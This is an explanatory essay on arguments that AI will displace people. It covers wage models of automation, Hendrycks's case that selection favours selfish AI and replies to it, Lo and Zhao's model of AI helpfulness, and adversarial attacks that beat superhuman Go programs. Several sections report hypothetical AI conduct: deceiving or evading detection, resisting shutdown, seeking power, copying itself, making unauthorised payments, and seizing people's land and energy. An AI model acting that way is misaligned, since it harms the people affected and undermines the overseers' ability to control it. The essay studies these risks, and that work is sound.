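Automation helps workers at first because they can concentrate on the tasks machines haven't taken over, which the machines' output makes more valuable. Once more than about 70% of tasks are automated, too many people compete for the remaining ones, and wages fall. Beyond ten elevenths of tasks, people also work alongside machines on automated tasks and earn what the same amount of capital would earn. Korinek and Suh call this a wage collapse, but the wage falls to the return on capital, not to zero. In the table, this is the same wage people would earn without any automation.

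The amount of capital in the table is fixed, but owners would respond to automation by building more machines, which would raise the value of the tasks that only people can do. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. When Korinek and Suh simulate an economy that automates 1% of its remaining tasks each year, and so never automates them all, wages rise forever. If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before the last tasks are automated, while output ends up growing by 18% a year. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three.

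Their results get worse for workers if production also needs a resource that nobody can make more of, such as land or minerals. When this resource earns 10% of all income, wages peak after about ten years, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarcer than capital. This happens even though there are always some tasks that only people can do.

Smith cites this model as evidence that comparative advantage still matters after full automation. But in the model, machines substitute for people equally well in every automated task, so neither has a comparative advantage in anything. The wage stays above zero because machines also cost something.

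In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) looks at where the economy ends up in the long run. He assumes that people discover how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. He calls work "bottleneck" if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with producing energy, growing food and advancing science. The rest is "supplementary" work, which perhaps includes the arts and hospitality.

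Restrepo finds that AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, though people may continue to do some of it as well. Restrepo argues that this is consistent with Ricardo's theory, even though many people take the theory to mean that each side should specialise completely. The reason is that when one trading partner is much larger, it makes both goods and sets their prices. In the hospital example, this happens when there is so much computing that the AI does some of the care as well as the research. People then earn exactly the ceiling, which is the cost of the computing that would replace them. People whose supplementary work isn't automated earn even less, since otherwise it would be worth automating.

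In Restrepo's basic model, the price of computing settles at a constant level above zero, as Smith argues it would, but wages stop rising too. In a second version, AI also does scientific research and makes everything more productive. Wages then keep rising, but output grows faster, by exactly the growth rate of computing. In both versions, labour's share of income approaches zero, and nearly all income goes to the owners of computing. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, but that "we would not be missed" in the AGI world.

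That end state could be far away. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and that one human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. By those estimates, eight billion brains together perform at least 80,000 times as many operations as the computers, and computing capacity would have to double between 16 and 23 times to match them. This comparison assumes that an AI needs as many operations as a brain to do the same work. That is far from true for arithmetic and may be false for many other tasks.

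Restrepo also argues that workers as a group can't end up worse off than they were before AI. They could always set up a zone without it, where they would work and earn as they did before. If they don't do so in a competitive market, they must already be earning at least as much. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument works only if labour and computing are the only scarce inputs. Workers in a zone without AI would still need land and energy, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them.

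Thompson and colleagues find the benefit to workers much less certain. Restrepo starts from an economy with no automation, but today's economy is already partly automated. In the table above, a worker who goes from no automation to full automation ends up with the same wage, but one who starts at 70% automation loses almost four fifths of it. Thompson and colleagues also warn that the owners of AI could gain enough political power to pay workers less than they produce. They criticise Restrepo's assumption that computing grows whatever it costs. Because of that assumption, the model can't settle Byrnes's question of whether supply or demand will grow faster.

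### Horses, land and sunlight

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky objects that the case for trade doesn't show that a worker produces more than someone else could make with the food, land and energy that keep the worker alive. He accepts that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but points out that the arithmetic assumes everyone's labour continues to exist. He notes that Native Americans' labour wasn't necessarily worth more to the arriving Europeans than Native Americans' land.

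In the hospital example, a carer who works eight hours a day saves 0.8 hours of AI computing. Her body runs on about 100 watts, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day. If an hour of AI computing uses one kilowatt-hour, the same energy would run the AI for 2.4 hours, three times the computing time she saves. The real gap would be larger, because growing, transporting and cooking food takes much more energy than the food contains. Anyone who controlled the energy and cared only about output would give it to the AI.

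Yudkowsky is writing about superintelligences that control the resources themselves. He calculates that Earth receives about 0.000000045% of the Sun's light, and compares asking a superintelligence to leave us that light to asking a man with $170 billion for $77. The sum is trivial to him, but he won't hand it over unless he wants to. This is a reply to people who think Earth is safe because the solar system is big. It doesn't show that the same would happen in an economy where people still own the land and energy.

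Smith accepts the economic part of the objection. Chips are specific to AI, but people also need energy and land, and the owners of AI might bid up the price of both until ordinary people can't afford food. He mentions that agribusiness uses most of the water in the Colorado River, which has sometimes left nearby households short. He expects most governments to step in before people starve, and in 2026 he described his article as a case for some kind of limit on data centres.

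Horses are the usual example of workers whose labour no longer paid for their upkeep. In *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee point out that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even while railways were spreading. Trains took over long journeys but created more work for horses at either end. Then cars, lorries and tractors took over that work. The number of horses and mules on US farms peaked at about 26 million in the late 1910s and had fallen to about 3 million by 1960.

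Horses kept a comparative advantage in pulling things even as machines replaced them. The economic historian Gregory Clark observes in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that horses could always have kept their jobs at some wage, but eventually that wage would not have paid for their feed. Smith thinks the cost of feed mattered less than the city land needed for stables and the human time that horses took up. In both explanations, owners had better uses for the resources a horse needed.

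People differ from horses in at least three economic respects. First, they own property. In the bottom row of the table, the economy produces 11 units per worker, of which 1 goes to wages and 10 go to the owners of capital. If everyone owned an equal share of the capital, everyone would be eleven times richer than in an economy without machines, however low wages were. Someone who owned no capital would have only the wage of 1 unit.

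Second, people in democracies can vote to tax the owners of capital and share out the proceeds. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing as a public resource and distributing the income from it. Property and the vote protect people only while they can keep them, which depends on who has control rather than on wages.

The third difference, that people buy things and horses don't, protects people less than the other two. Companies need customers who can pay, but those customers don't have to live on wages. Companies can sell to the owners of capital, to governments or to one another.

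### Work that people want a person to do

The United States again has between six and seven million horses, mostly because people enjoy riding, racing and showing them. Human workers could also be employed for reasons other than efficiency. The wage ceiling doesn't apply when customers want a person to do the work, because no amount of computing can supply one.

Chess players still attract audiences, even though programs have been better than the world champion for many years. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose spectators value human struggle and achievement. Commenters on Byrnes's post list jury service, notaries and entourages for the rich. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs", and mention priests and judges. They find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even after machines can do every task.

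Restrepo is more sceptical about work that depends on a human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that is always available, never gets tired and knows its patient perfectly, and asks whether anyone would insist on a human instead. He also doubts that parents would refuse a sick child better treatment because it came from a machine. People who now say they prefer a human doctor are comparing doctors with today's AI, and they might change their minds if the difference in results were large enough.

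Even a modest preference for human work could support many jobs if AI makes the economy much bigger. If workers now earn 60 units out of a total income of 100, and total income grows to 1,000, spending just 6% of it on human work would keep workers' total pay the same. But that money might go to very few workers. In chess, a few players can live on their prize money, and everyone else plays for pleasure or teaches. When Korinek and Suh allow for differences in skill, they find that a shrinking group of superstars could earn more and more while most people's labour loses its value.

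The customers also need an income from somewhere other than human work. Byrnes points out that if people can only serve other people, their wealth will dwindle as they spend it on goods that AI makes. Suppose people who own no capital spend a tenth of their income on one another's services and the rest on AI products. If they receive $100 from outside, they earn $10 from one another by spending it, then $1 by spending that $10, and so on, for a total of about $11. Owners of capital or governments have to keep supplying money for these jobs to continue.

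Byrnes concludes that if people have a lasting source of wealth, it hardly matters whether they are employable. That would be true if everyone had such a source, but if only some people do, working for them could be how everyone else gets a share of the wealth.

### What the labour market shows so far

Call centres are a natural place to look for early effects, because language models can do much of their work. Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them* reports that employment in the Philippine industry nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, while major US companies cut thousands of support jobs at home. One explanation for the growth is that customers want more of a service when it becomes cheaper to provide. If AI halves the human time that each call takes, the number of calls must more than double for employment to rise.

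Trade is another possible explanation. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when language is less of a barrier. For example, an early AI feature that translated eBay listings raised exports by 17.5%. If AI similarly helps companies move call centres abroad, the Philippines could gain jobs while other countries lose them, so its growth doesn't show that the industry is growing worldwide. Fortune also reports the view that call centres will survive because of AI's weaknesses, but in that case their jobs are safe only until the technology improves.

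Counting the layoffs that companies attribute to AI could overstate or understate its effect on employment. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because this sounds better to investors than weak sales. Another may use software to replace people who leave and never announce a layoff. The count also misses young people who never get hired.

Even with better data, we could not yet test the claim that people will lose out once machines are better at everything, because machines are not yet better at everything. We also can't simply extend the current trend, because wages may rise before they fall. In the table based on Korinek and Suh's model, wages more than quadruple as automation rises from nothing to 70%, and then fall back to where they started. Similarly, America had more horses in 1900 than ever before, but motor vehicles later replaced most of them. Falling wages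 would not settle the question either, because they could recover. Korinek and Suh also simulate a burst of rapid automation that leaves a long tail of difficult tasks to people, and wages collapse within a few years but start to recover after about nine years.

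## Who does the selecting, and what are they selecting for?

People who earn no wages may still be the people others work for. Children and most pensioners have no jobs, but schools and hospitals still serve them. The LessWrong writer overlooks this when concluding that humans are "selected against" by "any rational designer". A designer who picks a machine for a task rejects the human only as a way to do that task. When a family buys a dishwasher, nobody has to wash the plates by hand, but the machine still washes them for people to eat from.

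"Selected against" also has two meanings. In biology, selection acts against a trait when its carriers leave fewer descendants. In hiring, the phrase means only that someone or something else got the job. An argument that moves from the hiring sense to the biological one is incomplete without a reason why unemployment would lead to extinction.

A rational designer chooses good means to a goal, but rationality doesn't determine the goal, so calling the designer "rational" doesn't supply the missing reason. If a bus company wants to get its passengers home safely, it may be rational to replace the drivers, but not the passengers, because they are the people it wants to get home.

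This protects people only while the selector's goals include or depend on them. Being selected against therefore means different things for people under different selectors.

| Selector | What it selects for | What being "selected against" means for people |
|---|---|---|
| A human designer | Whatever the designer or client wants, which usually includes more than performance | They lose a task but can still benefit from it |
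| A competing firm or state | Profit, market share or military strength | They lose jobs and a say in decisions, even if everyone ends up worse off |
| Unguided evolution | Whatever leaves the most copies | Nobody rejects them, but their numbers may fall if the AI systems that spread happen to harm them |
| An AI with its own aims | Whatever serves those aims | They may lose anything the AI wants and can take, including their lives |

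### A human designer

Designers rarely want performance alone. Suppose a company has to choose between two AI agents for handling its invoices. The first completes 95% of its tasks but makes an unauthorised payment in 1% of all tasks. The second completes only 90% but makes no unauthorised payments. If each completed task is worth $10 and each unauthorised payment costs $1,000, the first agent loses an average of 50 cents per task and the second earns $9. A rational company would therefore choose the second agent, even though it completes fewer tasks.

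Microsoft has proposed a similar preference for its own models. In September 2026, THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* described a draft that puts human control ahead of capability, autonomy and completing tasks. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail a task if it can finish only by working around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training but planned to have a revised version guide development from 2027. The draft is therefore evidence of what one designer wants, but not of how Microsoft's models behave or whether the company will keep these priorities when a rival's model finishes more tasks.

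### Competing firms and states

Imagine two firms that use AI to trade electricity and employ people to check its decisions. Each firm makes $10 million a year in profit. A firm that removed its checkers would save $3 million, but its additional trading errors would cost each firm $2 million because both trade in the same market.

| Annual profit | Firm B keeps its checkers | Firm B removes its checkers |
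|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps its checkers | A: $10m, B: $10m | A: $8m, B: $11m |
| Firm A removes its checkers | A: $11m, B: $8m | A: $9m, B: $9m |

Firm A earns $1 million more by removing its checkers, whatever Firm B does. It earns $11 million instead of $10 million if Firm B keeps its checkers, and $9 million instead of $8 million if Firm B removes them. The same is true for Firm B, so both firms remove their checkers and earn $9 million each, though they would have earned $10 million each if both had kept them. The checkers lose their jobs, and if the errors also cause power cuts, the firms' customers suffer too.

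Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm weighs its $3 million saving against the $2 million of damage it does to itself, and ignores the $2 million of damage it does to its rival. More competitors make the problem worse. If ten firms each made the same removal, and each removal did $2 million of damage to every firm, each would lose $17 million a year.

A $2 million fine for removing the checkers, or a binding agreement between the firms, would be enough to make both firms keep them. No fine would be necessary if a firm's errors cost it $4 million instead of $2 million, because removing its checkers would then lose it money. The figures are invented and show only that rational choices can harm everyone who makes them. Whether a real industry works this way depends on how much of the damage falls on the firm that causes it.

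Two states might face the same choice over whether a person must approve every military strike. A state that removed people would gain speed, and no regulator could fine it for doing so. Handing such decisions to machines could also weaken people's control over what happens next, but even if it didn't, both states could end up less safe.

### Unguided evolution

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition will also shape what the machines are like. His 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* applies Darwin's theory to AI. Natural selection doesn't require genes or even living things. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions, and Hendrycks argues that AI development meets all of them:

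- **Variation.** Individuals differ from one another. Companies, armies and private users adapt AI systems to different purposes, with different goals and limits.
- **Heredity.** Later individuals resemble earlier ones. Developers copy, modify and imitate existing systems, and they reuse designs and training data even when they train a new model from scratch.
- **Differences in fitness.** Some variants spread more than others. Customers adopt some systems and abandon others, and competitors imitate the successful ones.

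These conditions are easy to meet. Hendrycks points out that web browsers evolve too. Internet Explorer lost its users, and Microsoft replaced it with Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's more successful Chrome. People don't generally fear browsers, so meeting these conditions isn't enough to show that whatever spreads will be dangerous.

Hendrycks therefore needs a further argument that selection will favour selfish AI. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI only to avoid getting caught. The second AI can do everything the first can, and occasionally something profitable that the first can't. Or suppose one AI is easy to switch off, while another is so deeply built into a company's daily work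 that switching it off would be very disruptive. More of the second kind will still be running a few years later. Hendrycks expects competition to reward such traits, along with deception and power-seeking. He also expects AI to evolve much faster than animals, because a new generation could take minutes.

Hendrycks also doubts that the reasons evolution sometimes produces kindness would make AIs kind to people. Animals help their relatives, but people and AIs are not related. Animals also help partners who return the favour, but people would have little to offer a far more capable AI. Cooperative groups can beat uncooperative ones, but a group of AIs that included people might lose to one that didn't. He doesn't think the outcome is inevitable, and suggests better training goals, internal safeguards resembling a conscience, and institutions that restrain competition.

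His definition of selfishness is very broad. He writes that an AI which takes over a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly, even if it intends nothing. By that standard, a tractor that replaces farm workers is selfish too. Evidence that machines are displacing workers therefore shows selfishness in his sense, but not a tendency to seek power or resist being switched off. He needs to show separately that selection favours those traits, and critics have attacked this part of his case.

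### Breeding or running wild

In *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's three conditions. But dogs meet them too, and breeders have made most dogs meek and obedient by seldom breeding those that attack people. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He shows that it applies to AI in a broad sense, which covers any process that meets the three conditions, including deliberate breeding. But his prediction that AI will be selfish relies on what happens in the wild, where nobody is choosing.

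They tell the two apart by who controls reproduction. Animals are domesticated if people decide which of them breed, and feral if they have escaped and choose for themselves. House cats are in between, since most find their own mates. By this criterion, AI is domesticated. People decided to build and release OpenAI's GPT-5. It did not arise from GPT-4 copying itself and competing with other models in the wild.

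Domesticated AI can still be dangerous. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army could select the AI that is best at killing. But the result still reflects what the breeder wants. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025), a shorter essay on the same subject, makes this point about rival states, arguing that a government may want robots that kill its enemies but no government wants robots that turn on their makers.

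Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AI systems would pose a grave danger to human societies if they reproduced without human supervision and competed to survive. Unlike him, they argue that commercial competition doesn't amount to this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. In 1988, a bomb destroyed a Pan Am airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland and exposed serious failures in the airline's security. The legal settlements contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. In terms of the two electricity traders, the courts and passengers increased the damage that a careless firm does to itself.

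Doing the same for AI is harder, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. Nuclear regulators can concentrate on a few well-understood ways for a reactor to fail, while a general-purpose AI could cause harm in many ways that nobody has listed. Engineers also understand aircraft far better than developers understand the inside of a large AI model. People can still select AI systems deliberately, but both differences make it harder for them to get what they want.

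*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, April 2026), is the main rejoinder. They similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without them, but they think AI is moving towards the second kind. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes and answers their objections.

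One objection is that nobody controls the copying of AI as a whole. Once a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, anyone can copy and modify them. A company may select for docility, but a social media platform may then select for whatever keeps people scrolling, and markets may reward an early release over a safe one. Boudry replies that dog breeding was never centralised either. Thousands of breeders wanted different things, which made it less likely that one type of dog would take over. An AI bred to be addictive is harmful in the way cigarettes are, because of what its makers want.

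This is a better reply to the claim that competition breeds selfish machines than to the worry about competition itself. Both electricity traders in the table choose deliberately, yet neither wants the result. Similarly, breeders can control every act of copying without anyone controlling the overall outcome.

Müller and colleagues also object that farmers never bred cattle for intelligence, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, the ability that has kept people in charge of cattle. Boudry answers that programmers have spent decades selecting chess programs for strength without making them any harder to control. That is true, but a chess program can only suggest moves, so it is weak evidence about an agent that can send email and spend money.

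In their *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller and colleagues argue that even careful breeding can go wrong, because people can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour in tests, which may miss rare disasters. If an AI fails catastrophically once in 100,000 uses, a test of 10,000 uses has about a 90% chance of missing the problem, but a million uses would produce about ten catastrophes. They also think there is a trade-off between how useful an AI is and how easily people can control it, which would give competitors a reason to sacrifice control. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without being explicitly told to.

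In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that people will probably have to select AI by its outward traits. He points out that dog breeders did this for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. Their methods made the average dog gentle, but dogs bred for gentleness still sometimes bite. A bite does limited damage, while a similar failure in an AI could do much more.

The two sides agree more on policy than their titles suggest. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. Müller and colleagues want central human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary. A ban would need a test for when a system has started to evolve by itself, and Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, complain that regulators don't yet have one.

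Even if Boudry and Friederich are right, people could still lose their work to machines. Their argument is about whether AI will become selfish, but employers can replace workers with docile machines, and most would probably prefer a docile machine to a selfish one.

### AI that depends on people for repairs

Samuel Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because they would depend on people to maintain and reproduce them. In a 2026 draft paper, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao use a mathematical model to work out when this would be true.

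In their model, AI systems belong to families that share the same software and infrastructure. In each cycle of training and deployment, a system can either use all its resources to make more copies of itself or give up some of them to help people. Each family has its own inherited tendency to help. In a normal cycle, helping is a disadvantage because it leaves fewer copies. Even if the help makes people richer, the disadvantage remains, because rival families that never helped benefit from richer people too.

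Occasionally, a flaw in shared software or a power failure disables a whole family of systems at once, and someone has to restore them. If people mostly restore the systems that have been helpful, helping improves a family's chance of surviving such failures. A family that never helps grows fastest in normal cycles, but if it can't repair itself and people restore only helpful systems, the first shared failure wipes it out. Because growth multiplies from cycle to cycle, a single multiplication by zero cancels all earlier gains. A family that always helps survives the failures but grows slowly the rest of the time. Over the long run, a family that helps some of the time can outgrow both.

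When people offer only repairs, and no other reward, the share of helpful activity that selection favours is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a)/(2s − 1)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number, and one if it gives more than one. Here p is the chance of a shared failure in each cycle, and c is the fraction of its resources that a system gives up by helping. The accuracy of people's repairs is s, which must be above one half. An accuracy of 95% means that people restore 95% of the helpful systems and 5% of the others. Finally, a is the AI's ability to repair itself, as a fraction of what people's repairs provide.

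Suppose a shared failure has a 2% chance of happening in each cycle and helping costs a system 10% of its resources. The formula then gives these shares of helpful activity:

| Accuracy of people's repairs | AI can't repair itself | AI's own repairs are worth 10% of people's | AI's own repairs are worth 25% of people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
| 90% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
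| 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If AI can't repair itself at all, any helpful behaviour lasts only if people's accuracy is above about 85.5%. Even if people are perfectly accurate, helpful behaviour disappears once AI can do about 20% as much for itself as people do for it. AI can therefore stop benefiting from helping people before it is even half independent.

People can do better by also rewarding helpful systems in normal cycles. If they identified those systems with perfect accuracy, a reward equal to 10% of a system's normal growth would fully offset what it loses by helping in this example, and selection would favour systems that always help.

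Both conditions can fail over time. Families that invest in their own repairs may outgrow those that help people. If people can provide only a fixed amount of repair work, each system gets less as the AI population grows. People may also stop taking care over which systems they restore, because checking takes effort and the benefits go to everyone else. The public then faces the same dilemma as the electricity traders. Direct restrictions on AI don't necessarily solve the problem, because heavy penalties can favour systems that evade imperfect checks over systems that help.

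### When some help is too little

Helpful behaviour can persist and still not be enough to keep people alive. In Lo and Zhao's model, helpful AI activity makes the human population grow faster, unhelpful activity makes it grow more slowly, and both effects get stronger as AI systems outnumber people. If these effects can grow without limit, the share of AI activity that people need to be helpful is the harm from unhelpful activity divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit from helpful activity. When the harm and benefit are equally strong, that share is at least half.

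In the table, perfectly accurate repairs and a small capacity for self-repair leave only 10% of AI activity helpful, though that share could last indefinitely. If AI can also outgrow the human population without human repairs, people in the model die out even while some AI systems are still helping them.

The result is different if AI can't repair itself at all. As the human population shrinks, people can repair less, so each shared failure destroys more of the AI population. Fewer AI systems do less harm, so people can recover. Lo and Zhao prove that the human population can't shrink to nothing in this case, as long as AI's influence has some limit. AI's complete dependence on people for repair therefore protects people even when AI is not very helpful, which supports part of Butler's guess.

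When AI can repair itself, the outcome may depend on luck. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, assuming that a larger human population could do more repairs. In 52% of them, AI became helpful enough within ten human generations for lasting human growth. Of the two runs they describe in detail, people flourished in the one with five shared failures in the first human generation and declined towards extinction in the one with a single failure. The extra failures had slowed the growth of AI, which gave people time to become numerous enough to matter to it.

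Lo and Zhao derive the two thresholds and the result that survival can require more help than selection favours. They assume that helping leaves an AI with fewer copies, that a failure can hit a whole family at once, and that systems in the same family act independently of one another. They also assume that any AI that isn't helping people is harming them. The last assumption matters most for the predictions of extinction. If unhelpful AI merely ignored people, the human population in the model would keep growing even if no AI ever helped.

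The model also leaves out the companies that currently decide which AI systems to copy. Nobody knows realistic values for its main quantities, and Lo and Zhao describe the thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. Selection can also be slow. In three examples of what happens after people stop restricting AI, the population typically took 12 to 45 human generations to settle near the level of helpfulness that selection favoured. Even 12 generations is about 300 years, and conditions would surely change in that time.

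In the model, the AI families compete with one another, and the human population shrinks as a side effect. Nobody compares a person with a machine and picks the machine, so the model has no "rational designer" of the kind the LessWrong writer describes.

### An AI with its own aims

Unguided evolution might not last long among very capable machines. Boudry and Friederich suspect that a superintelligent AI would plan its own development. An AI with its own aims would then do the selecting, as in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

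Yudkowsky and Soares's efficiency argument is plausible if the AI values people only for what they can do. But an AI could also value people for their own sake, and then a more efficient machine would be no substitute. Someone who wants her grandmother to be happy can't achieve this more easily with a different grandmother. Likewise, an AI that wanted people to flourish would have to keep people, even if machines could build power plants faster.

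Yudkowsky and Soares think such an AI is very unlikely. They accuse optimists of starting from an outcome they like and then inventing reasons why an AI would want it. In their view, scenarios in which an AI does something else far outnumber those in which it builds a flourishing human civilisation.

Counting scenarios doesn't establish how likely they are. A car's parts can be put together in far more ways that don't work than ways that do, but car factories mostly produce working cars. The number of bad outcomes matters if developers can't accurately control which preferences an AI ends up with, and Yudkowsky and Soares's organisation argues separately that they can't. That argument is about how training works, and it doesn't directly depend on how many tasks machines do better than people, or by how much.

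If they are right about training, being selected against by this AI would be much worse than losing a job to a machine. An employer who dismisses a worker normally has no claim on the worker's house or food. An AI that placed no value on people might want the land and energy that keep them alive, and if it were powerful enough, it could take both without first comparing people with machines at any task.

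## Does the argument treat reliability as if it were agency?

An AI that took people's land and energy would need aims of its own, and it would have to keep pursuing them when people tried to stop it. Step 2 of the argument, that someone can build a more reliable machine for each task, involves neither aims nor resistance, but step 6, that machines decide what happens, requires both. The objection is that the LessWrong writer gets from step 2 to step 6 by equivocation, using a word in two senses as if they were one.

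*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* uses the word "reliable". A lathe cuts metal rods to a diameter of 20 millimetres more reliably than a person with a file, meaning that more of its rods fall within limits an engineer set beforehand. Calculators are more reliable than people in the same sense. A lathe stops if somebody unplugs it, but nobody would call it unreliable for that, because its job never included cutting rods against the wishes of the people around it.

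Later in the post, the writer praises people's ability to keep themselves alive, learn and change their values, then adds that a machine could easily be "consistently slightly more reliable at it". Here "it" means intelligence, which the writer has defined as choosing what happens despite obstacles and opposition.

| | Meeting a specification | Choosing despite opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Where the post relies on it | The five sentences about tasks | The definition of intelligence |
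| Example | A lathe cutting rods | A professional gamer beating a team that is trying to win |
| Who sets the goal | Whoever assigns the task | The system itself |
| What happens when someone interferes | The machine may simply stop | The system finds another way |
| Whether machines already beat people at it, according to the writer | Yes, at any task | No, because today's language models "aren't intelligent" |

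The writer could reply that choosing despite opposition is also a "task or behaviour", so step 2 covers it. Step 6 would then follow, but step 2 would be false by the writer's own account. The writer says that people can "already" build a better machine for any task, but also that language models aren't particularly dangerous and that nobody has yet built the machine that would be. Without such a machine, people are still better at at least one task.

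No published reply to the post seems to raise this objection. It comes from a wider debate about whether AI systems will be tools or agents.

### Success on average and success against an opponent

Reliability also differs mathematically from the ability to overcome opposition, because reliability is an average over situations, while success against a capable opponent depends on the worst situation that the opponent can find and create. A machine that succeeds in 99 out of 100 possible situations will succeed 99% of the time if situations arise at random. But an opponent who knows which situation defeats the machine, and can bring that situation about, will beat it every time.

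Ordinary tests measure average performance. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, made an agent's tools fail at random, but nobody in their experiments was trying to find the failure that would hurt the agent most. The LessWrong writer's argument requires reliability against people who are trying to do that, since the AI in the post must make better decisions than "any combination of humans adversarial to it".

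### What the game example proves

The writer uses Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five, to illustrate the value of a small advantage. Ratings go up to about 14,000, and an average player has between 2,000 and 2,500. The writer estimates that an extra 1,500 points for one player triples the team's odds of winning, which would raise an even chance to 75%. The best players are about 12,000 points above someone rated 2,000, or eight steps of 1,500. Tripling the odds eight times gives 6,561 to 1. The writer thinks the real odds are even more lopsided, because practice has removed the top players' exploitable weaknesses.

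But a lead of 12,000 points is large. A player with a slight lead of 150 points, a tenth of one step, has odds of 3^0.1 to 1, or about 1.12 to 1, and wins 52.7% of games. A slight advantage like this becomes decisive only over many games. The player has a 71% chance of winning most of 101 games and a 96% chance of winning most of 1,001.

The effect is greater when winners keep what they win. Imagine two players who have 100 chips between them and stake one chip on each game until one player has them all. If a player wins each game with probability p, loses with probability q and starts with n chips, the chance of ending up with all 100 is

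[1 − (q/p)^n] / [1 − (q/p)^100]

| Chips at the start | Chance of winning them all with equal skill | Chance with a 150-point advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 67% |
| 50 | 50% | 99.6% |

This supports the writer's claim better than the 6,561 to 1 figure does. A player who wins barely more than half of the games will probably win all the chips, even after starting with only a tenth of them.

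But this result depends on rules that make both players stay at the table and keep making small bets. If each has 50 chips and the weaker player can insist on staking all of them on one game, that player's chance of winning everything rises from 0.4% to 47.3%. The weaker player could also leave, recruit friends or stop the other player from playing. Real conflicts allow all of these, but they also allow the stronger side to cheat, so looser rules don't always favour people.

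The video game also gives both teams the same starting resources. In chess, an ordinary club player can often beat Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, if Stockfish starts without its queen. A version of another program, Leela, does much better because its developers trained it to play without a queen. Skill can therefore make up for some missing resources, but a rating from even games doesn't show how much.

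Most importantly, the example assumes a contest in which both teams want to win and only one can. A rating can help predict the winner, but it can't show that a machine people built to do their accounts would compete with them at all.

### Did practice remove the weaknesses?

OpenAI has tried something close to the writer's example. In 2019, its system OpenAI Five beat the world champions at a version of Dota 2 limited to 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. OpenAI then let the public play against the system, which won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or about 172 for every loss. Only 29 of the 3,193 teams beat it, but they won 42 games between them, so some teams won more than once. This suggests that those teams had found a weakness and hadn't just been lucky.

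Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues found a much worse weakness in Go. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), they trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo, which is far stronger than any human player. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it played Go so badly that human amateurs could beat it. It got KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't respond to the threat until it was too late to save the stones.

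People could learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play. The writer's method of converting results into odds would rate Pelrine as far stronger than the program, though he would have lost almost every game playing normally. A single rating can't accurately represent the strength of a program that beats nearly everyone but loses to one trick.

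The weakness was hard to fix. Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024): training the program on examples of the trap, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different kind of neural network. Some stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring.

These results contradict the writer's claim that skill removes exploitable weaknesses, at least for Go programs of that period. They are less reassuring about conflicts between people and AI. The attacker could practise without limit against an opponent that never learned from its defeats, and people learned the trick from a program. An AI that expected an attack might not give anyone a copy to practise on. AI could also search for people's blind spots, although it can't reset a person and replay the same conversation.

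### Tools and agents

In this debate, a tool is a system that answers a question or does a limited job and then leaves people to decide what happens next. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave the example of Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it but doesn't try to make the driver follow it. If AI systems remain tools, they could become better than people at every calculation, diagnosis and design without pursuing any goal.

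In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Branwen replies to this hope with two reasons why agents would perform better. The first is that agents can act without waiting for people. A trading system can't use an opportunity that lasts a tenth of a second if a supervisor needs ten seconds to approve the trade. The second is that agency helps a system learn. A system that can choose which data to examine, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem should become more capable than one that just takes in whatever it receives. Selectors who care only about performance would then end up with agents.

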